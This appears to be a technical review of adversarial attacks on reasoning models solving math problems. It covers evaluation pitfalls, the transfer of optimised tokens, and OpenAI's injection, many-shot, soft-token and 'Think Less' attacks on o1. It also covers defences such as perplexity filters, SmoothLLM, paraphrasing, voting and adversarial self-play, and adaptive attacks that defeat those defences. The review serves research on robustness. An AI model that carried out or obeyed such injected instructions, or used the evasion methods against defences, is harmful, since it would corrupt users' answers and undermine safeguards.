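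Greedy decoding removes random draws but not all variation between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078 when 1 is added. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half a step.

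*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which hardware adds numbers depends on how many prompts it processes together, so other prompts in the batch can change a prompt's output. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote a different token at position 58 when the software ran eight copies of a prompt together instead of one. Batches of 32 and 128 copies matched the single run. The demonstration used only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such changes occur.

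Yuan and colleagues measured how accuracy varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy under greedy decoding, in percentage points. FP32 is a 32-bit number format with much smaller rounding errors.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
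| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

On AIME, the two reasoning models varied most. They write long solutions, which offer more chances for a close choice between two tokens to change. In one such case, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.8% and 43.9% under one setting, and 46.64% and 46.65% under another. The small figures for MATH-500 may also understate how many answers changed, because answers that became wrong can be offset by others that became right.

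Runs differ in their text far more often than in their score. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs, though many of those outputs may still have contained the same answer.

Rounding differences between batch sizes can easily mislead a token search. The search may test hundreds of candidates in one large batch, and someone later runs the best one alone. If the flip depended on a rounding error, it can disappear. Running the clean prompts at several batch sizes measures how often rounding alone flips the answer. FP32 nearly eliminates the problem but uses more memory and time.

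### Wrong answers that come from grading

An insertion can also lower the score without causing a mathematical error, by disrupting the form of the reply. When Shi and colleagues put their symbols at the end of the input, the model just repeated them, so accuracy fell to 0% on both MATH-500 and AIME. The usual formula gives a flip rate of 100% in this case.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested fixed filler sequences placed before the answers to four-digit multiplication problems, with the models answering without reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right with no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly 0%. With the word lists, the model wrote long replies instead of short answers, so the drop doesn't show that the lists damaged its ability to multiply.

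Baseline scores can reveal the same problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores about 52% on MATH-500 in Shi and colleagues' tests but 92.8% in *MSCR*'s. Most of that gap must come from differences in the prompt, the length limit or the grading. If the length limit cuts off some replies, an insertion that makes replies slightly shorter could raise the score without improving the mathematics, and one that makes them longer could lower it.

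The flip rate can depend heavily on how the grader treats missing answers. Suppose a model solves 100 problems, but with an insertion it still solves only 80 of them, gives a wrong number on 5, and hits the length limit on 15. The flip rate is 20% if unfinished replies count as wrong. If the grader drops them, as *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) does in a benchmark of logic problems, the rate is 5 out of 85, or 6%. That benchmark reports the number of dropped replies separately, so readers can calculate the rate both ways.

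Some graders make it impossible to tell unfinished replies from wrong answers. The grader in *From Noise to Diversity* looks for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the reply. A solution cut off at the limit of 3,072 tokens is therefore likely to be graded on an intermediate result and recorded as an ordinary wrong answer. Rerunning the unfinished replies with a higher limit would show which ones were heading for the right answer. Rounding also affects reply length. In Yuan and colleagues' tests under BF16, the length of a reasoning model's reply to the same AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, so the batch size alone can determine whether a reply finishes within the limit.

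### What a convincing experiment reports

- The number of complete solutions the search checked per problem, and every length, symbol and position it tried.
- The flip rate for random tokens with the same length, positions, banned tokens and number of tries.
- The flip rate between repeated clean runs, with the same decoding settings, hardware, batch size and number format.
- The results of fresh reruns of each winning string and, for a universal trigger, of tests on held-out problems.
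- Flips and recoveries for each problem, with separate counts of wrong numbers, unreadable answers and unfinished replies.

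## Do the tokens carry over to other models, and do longer reasoning or defences stop them?

Adversarial tokens may fail outside the setting where a search found them. An attacker may need them to work on new problems, on another model, or on the same model with a different chat template or decoding setting. A universal trigger has to work on new problems by definition. An attacker who can't see the target's weights usually has to search on another model and hope the tokens also work on the target. Most attackers also don't know the exact template and temperature, because whoever runs the model chooses them.

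### New problems

The clearest evidence on math comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which optimised soft tokens on one set of problems and tested them on another. With no limit on the vectors, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. So one fixed insertion can control the answers to many unseen problems, at least when it doesn't have to consist of real tokens. Chen and colleagues used real tokens on math, but they ran a new search for each problem, so their results don't measure this kind of transfer.

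Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that a jailbreak trigger can carry over well to new requests but poorly to new models. Most triggers optimised on models that had learned safe behaviour from example replies also worked on new requests from five domains. But triggers transferred inconsistently across 13 open models. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies were extremely hard to jailbreak even with triggers optimised directly on them, so some of the failures are probably due more to the target model's resistance than to the trigger being too model-specific.

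A jailbreak trigger can be designed to produce the same compliant opening on every request. Designing a targeted math trigger is harder if it has to produce a different wrong number for each problem. The closest math equivalent of a jailbreak trigger is one that makes the model give the same answer, such as 42, to every problem.

### New models

Readable text is more likely than unreadable token sequences to carry over to other models, because different models learn similar meanings for the same sentence. One in five of the CatAttack prompts that made DeepSeek V3 answer incorrectly also made DeepSeek R1 answer incorrectly.

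Most transfer results for optimised inputs on math problems concern the length of the reply. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* reports that its ten-token suffixes, found on two small distilled models, also lengthened the output of o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Ten random tokens did not lengthen the two small models' reasoning on GSM8K (496 tokens with them and 574 without for the Llama model, 167 and 169 for the Qwen model), so the added length on those models came from the optimisation.

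*Inducing Overthink* (2026) used a genetic algorithm to evolve inputs on Qwen3-14B, then tested them on other models. On GSM8K, replies grew to 4.4 times their usual length for Qwen3-Thinking and 3.9 times for OpenAI's o3. On MATH, DeepSeek-R1's replies grew to 7.1 times their usual length.

Token sequences that cause wrong answers may carry over to other models less easily than those that lengthen the reasoning. Reasoning models tend to recheck their work, so a prompt that triggers rechecking in one may well trigger it in another. A wrong answer often depends on two tokens being almost equally likely in the middle of a solution, which may not be true in another model.

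Unreadable strings also depend on the tokeniser and the weights, which differ between models. A search optimises a sequence of tokens from one vocabulary, and a model with another vocabulary splits the same text into different tokens. GCG also follows the gradients of one particular model, and it often ends up with rare tokens. These tokens appear too seldom in training for different models to learn the same meaning for them, so an odd side effect in one model may not occur in another.

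*Snare* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of the weights alone. It compares base models with versions altered by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the architecture. Jailbreak suffixes that worked well on a base model almost never worked on its altered version, and vice versa. But the alteration was a defence meant to disrupt suffix searches, so suffixes might transfer better after ordinary fine-tuning.

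### The same model in another setting

The suffixes in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* worked about as well with sampling as with greedy decoding. On GSM8K, they made the Llama model's reasoning about three times as long as normal with either method. They made Qwen's reasoning about nine times as long with greedy decoding and eight times as long with sampling.

Jailbreaks written for o1-preview at one level of reasoning effort mostly failed at other levels. OpenAI's researchers had 40 people write jailbreaks at five levels and collected 20 successful prompts per level. They then tried each prompt at the other four levels. At the lowest level, 36% of the 80 prompts written for other levels succeeded, compared with 30%, 21%, 20% and 19% at the four higher levels.

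There seems to be no comparable measurement of how well adversarial tokens work on math problems under a new chat template. The template puts its own tokens right before the reply, so a search run without it optimises the adversarial tokens for a different input.

### OpenAI's experiments on math

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, from January 2025, asks whether a model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer. The models were o1-preview and o1-mini, with no special training against the attacks. Each prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, then gave the attacker's text between those tags, and ended with a math problem. The problems were additions, multiplications and questions from MATH. (The study describes the sums as two-digit, but its figure captions call them four-digit.)

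The attacker tried to make the model answer either 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. For 74 + 98, these would be 42, 173 and 1,204. The last two require the model to solve the problem and then change the result, so confusing it isn't enough.

The many-shot attack filled the space between the tags with worked examples that all ended in the kind of wrong answer the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, success fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. With the "times 7" goal, success rose before it fell. The researchers think it rose at first because a model that reasons very little can't carry out the attacker's instruction.

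In another attack, a language model wrote the adversarial text, received feedback on why it had failed, and tried again up to 25 times. It produced fake system notices and new definitions of the word "ignore". One attempt consisted of the numbers from 1 to 41, which makes 42 the obvious continuation. Success again tended to fall with more reasoning, but the graphs are hard to interpret because they plot the reasoning used in a whole series of attempts, which ends at the first success. If this is the total, early successes will show less reasoning because they took fewer attempts, and that would explain part of the trend.

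Both attacks use readable text, either an argument for a wrong answer or an instruction to give one. The soft-token attack is closer to a search for meaningless tokens. The researchers sampled the models' reasoning on the training problems, added the attacker's answer at the end, and adjusted the soft tokens to make the whole text more likely. This is the same method as keeping a sampled solution and replacing its last line, except that it uses gradient descent instead of token swaps.

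One test problem asked for the smallest positive integer $b$ for which $x^2 + bx + 2008$ factors into two binomials with integer coefficients. With one unrestricted soft token in the prompt, the model listed the factor pairs of 2008, found that 8 and 251 have the smallest sum, and stated that the answer was 259. It also noted that it should ignore the text between the tags, but then wrote "Answer: 42". The attack left the reasoning correct and changed only the last step, as the training objective required.

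Unrestricted soft tokens can grow to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, so the researchers also tested a version in which they repeatedly scaled the vectors back to the average length of a real token's embedding. More reasoning weakened the attack with these rescaled tokens, but with enough of them it still worked quite well at the highest reasoning levels tested. In one example, the model described the strange token differently each time it tried to read it, then correctly answered that 86 × 72 is 6,192.

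### What soft tokens say about real ones

Soft tokens can give an upper bound on what real tokens could do. Every real token has an embedding, and a soft token is free to take that value. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of real embeddings and $S(e)$ is the success rate with embeddings $e$ in the $L$ inserted positions, then

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{V}^L} S(e) \;\le\; \sup_{e \in (\mathbb{R}^d)^L} S(e)$$

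where $d$ is the number of entries in an embedding. The best soft tokens are at least as good as the best real ones of the same number, and probably much better, since rounding them to real tokens tends to destroy the effect.

The inequality applies to the best possible vectors, though, and an experiment measures only the ones that training found. OpenAI's researchers say that limiting the vectors' length made optimisation harder and left them less sure that no stronger attack exists. The limit also excludes real tokens with longer-than-average embeddings. They trained one insertion for many problems, and a search on a single problem might do better. A low success rate for soft tokens is therefore encouraging, but real tokens could still succeed more often. If the rate is high, the model has a weakness, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone can exploit it with typed text.

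### Where more reasoning did not help

An attacker can try to prevent a model from reasoning. The study's "Think Less" attack combined 64 examples with a prompt, found by human testers, that makes a model reason less than usual. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. An operator could notice this attack because unusually short reasoning is easy to monitor.

At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. The researchers describe models getting stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". But the long reasoning could also be an effect of an attack that is already working, which confuses the model and makes it write more. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, forced extra reasoning came with higher accuracy on GSM8K, so length alone probably isn't what causes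 the wrong answers.

Outside math, extra reasoning helped little when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra reasoning lowered the success rate of an attack using images altered to fool another company's model only from 46% to 39%.

### The dispute over extra reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust, using 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached its budget, the program cut it off and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, the program added "Wait," to keep it going.

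As its reasoning budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the instructions hidden in a document to ignoring about 75%. It also became better at not revealing a secret in its prompt. More reasoning made little difference to how it handled harmful requests. These results support OpenAI's finding, as long as only the final reply matters.

Wu and colleagues then counted an attack as successful if the unwanted text appeared anywhere in the reasoning. By that standard, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one in $L$ tokens is

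$$\Pr \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.001$, that probability is 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Some decline is inevitable with this measure, because later tokens can't remove earlier ones. The decline matters for leaked secrets, but much less for math, where a solution may contain a wrong number, correct it, and still end in the right answer.

McDonald and colleagues raise a more serious objection for optimised tokens, arguing that reasoning protects a model only if it can still follow instructions after reading the attacked input, and that this ability depends on whether its training data contained similar inputs. They tested this on models that answer questions about images, using gradients to alter an image until the model produced a chosen insult. They then added an instruction not to let text in the image influence the answer.

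For a model with extensive training on altered images, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, making the attack much less successful. It made almost no difference for a moderately trained model (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack succeeded outright on a model without this training. Each figure is an average of only two runs. Reasoning also helped most when the model was already fairly robust.

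If the same holds for text, reasoning should protect a model better against a sentence about cats than against a string of rare tokens. OpenAI's soft tokens are a partial test of this, and the results are mixed. More reasoning did help against the length-limited ones, even though they resemble nothing in the training data. In the factoring example, the attack changed the model's answer even though the model understood that it should ignore the marked text, so a failure to follow instructions doesn't seem to explain that case.

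The closest test of longer reasoning on math with real tokens comes from Chen and colleagues, who attacked two models that write out their reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, fell from 61.0% to 42.7% when the search could insert five tokens. The model distilled from R1, which is trained to reason at length, fell only from 98.0% to 95.0%. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, Llama lost 21 points and the distilled model lost 15. These results fit the claim that reasoning helps, but the distilled model is also larger and better at arithmetic. A cleaner test would run a new GCG search on one model at each of several reasoning budgets.

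### Filters, rewriting and voting

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that contain improbable text, so it doesn't catch readable distractions. It uses a language model to compute the average negative log-probability of the tokens, and GCG strings usually score very high. But the filter can miss a short string in a long problem. If 100 ordinary tokens average 3 and five inserted ones average 12, the average for the whole prompt rises only to 3.4. Scoring the prompt in short stretches would expose the string, but it would also flag unusual names, long numbers and LaTeX. Each clean problem the filter rejects is a lost answer, so rejecting 2% of them lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to about 93%.

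*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) tests two defences, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, against jailbreaks, including ones found with GCG. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's replies. This exploits the fragility of optimised strings. Cherepanova and Zou found that most of these strings stopped working when a single token changed.

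Random character changes can also damage the math problem itself. If a program changes 10% of the characters at random, a problem with eight digits keeps all of them only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). The other copies may contain a different problem, which the model could solve correctly and still give the wrong answer to the original. Taking the most common answer might still give the right result, since the damaged copies would tend to disagree with one another. Leaving digits and operators unchanged would be safer, but an attacker could then build the insertion out of them.

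In a paraphrasing defence, a model rewords the whole prompt. This should destroy most unreadable strings, but *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* notes earlier findings that it can lower performance and that an attacker may find text whose paraphrase is the original attack. Even without an attacker, a careless paraphrase could change a math problem's meaning by altering a small word, such as turning "by 150%" into "to 150%", as one of *MSCR*'s edits did.

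Retokenising the prompt into unusual pieces keeps the wording intact, so it changes the prompt less than paraphrasing does. But models learn arithmetic on numbers split in a particular way, and 1092 may be harder to handle as "1", "09" and "2". Splitting only the words would avoid that problem, but it is unclear whether that would still stop an attack on math.

Majority voting samples several solutions and returns the most common answer. Whether it helps depends on how often the inserted tokens make the model answer wrongly. Suppose a model gives either the correct answer or one particular wrong one. If a single solution is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 11 solutions is wrong only 8% of the time, but if a single solution is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 75% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors from weak attacks but increases errors from strong ones. It normally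 doesn't reduce accuracy without an attack on problems where the correct answer is the most common one, but 11 votes take 11 times the computation. Wu and colleagues name voting as a largely unexplored defence.

### Training on corrupted text

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In the form that OpenAI's study gives, it looks for a model $f$ that does well even under the worst allowed change to each input:

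$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ its answer, $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is high for wrong answers, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of changes that leave the correct answer the same. Training this way takes a lot of compute because each step includes an attack. The developer must also choose $\mathcal{T}$ in advance, and the model may remain vulnerable to any change outside it.

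In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and solver. They cut off a correct solution to a MATH problem partway through and have the model write a misleading version of the next stretch. The same model then continues from there. It earns a reward as attacker when the final answer is wrong and as solver when it is right.

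At first the solver almost never recovers, so there are few successes to learn from. The researchers show the solver both the correct and the corrupted stretch, let it write a short repair, and train it to produce such repairs without that help. The tests below used corruptions written by GPT-5, which was not used in this training.

| Model | GSM8K, normal problems | GSM8K, corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
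| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7% → 70.3% | 12.4% → 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9% → 72.4% | 14.3% → 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% → 82.9% | 13.8% → 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 93.7% | 14.7% → 98.7% |

Figures in the right-hand column can be higher than those in the middle one because they cover only problems that the model had solved in all four attempts. The repairs were essential, as the smallest model reached only 34.4% on corrupted reasoning without them. With repairs written by GPT-5, it reached 52.7%. Li and colleagues explain that the model learns more from corrections it might have written itself.

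The training raised clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. But the starting scores are low. *MSCR* measured 83.1% on GSM8K for the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that starts at 58.7% here, so some of the gain may come from fixing unfinished or badly formatted replies. The training also teaches models to repair errors in their reasoning, and nobody tested the trained models against optimised tokens in the prompt. It could help if such tokens work by causing an early mistake, but it would probably help less against an attack that leaves the reasoning correct and changes the last line.

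*Seirênes* (2026) trains a model to resist misleading hints, which are closer to CatAttack's sentences than to GCG strings. One role writes the hints and earns a reward based on how much they lower the model's success, while the other learns to solve problems despite them. Training also includes a separate stream of problems without hints, to protect accuracy on ordinary problems.

### Why a failed search doesn't prove robustness

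One working insertion is enough to prove that a model has a weakness, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because a different program, a different objective or a larger budget might find one. In the 2024 competition with planted triggers, for example, one team nearly matched the true trigger's effect on a model where another team's triggers had a much weaker effect.

Defences make this problem worse because they can obstruct the search without removing the weakness. GCG needs gradients from the answer back to the inserted tokens, and a paraphraser blocks them because its output consists of sampled words. A string found by running GCG on the bare model will usually fail when tested behind the paraphraser. An attacker who knows about the paraphraser would use a gradient-free search that runs each candidate through it and scores the candidate by the model's final answer. Against voting,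 the score would be the share of samples with the wrong answer, and against a perplexity filter, the search would also penalise improbable text.

The defence in *Snare* deliberately changes how gradient-based searches behave, so GCG should have a low success rate against it whether or not other harmful strings exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defence could break most of the published defences it examined, including ones that had looked strong in their original tests.

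An experimenter can make a negative result more convincing by planting a trigger in a copy of the model and checking that the search finds it. If it does, the search is at least strong enough to detect a weakness of that size. The experimenter can also try soft tokens, which are input vectors that don't have to match any real token. If these change the answer easily but the token search fails, the model is vulnerable to some input vectors, and a better search may still find real tokens with the same effect.
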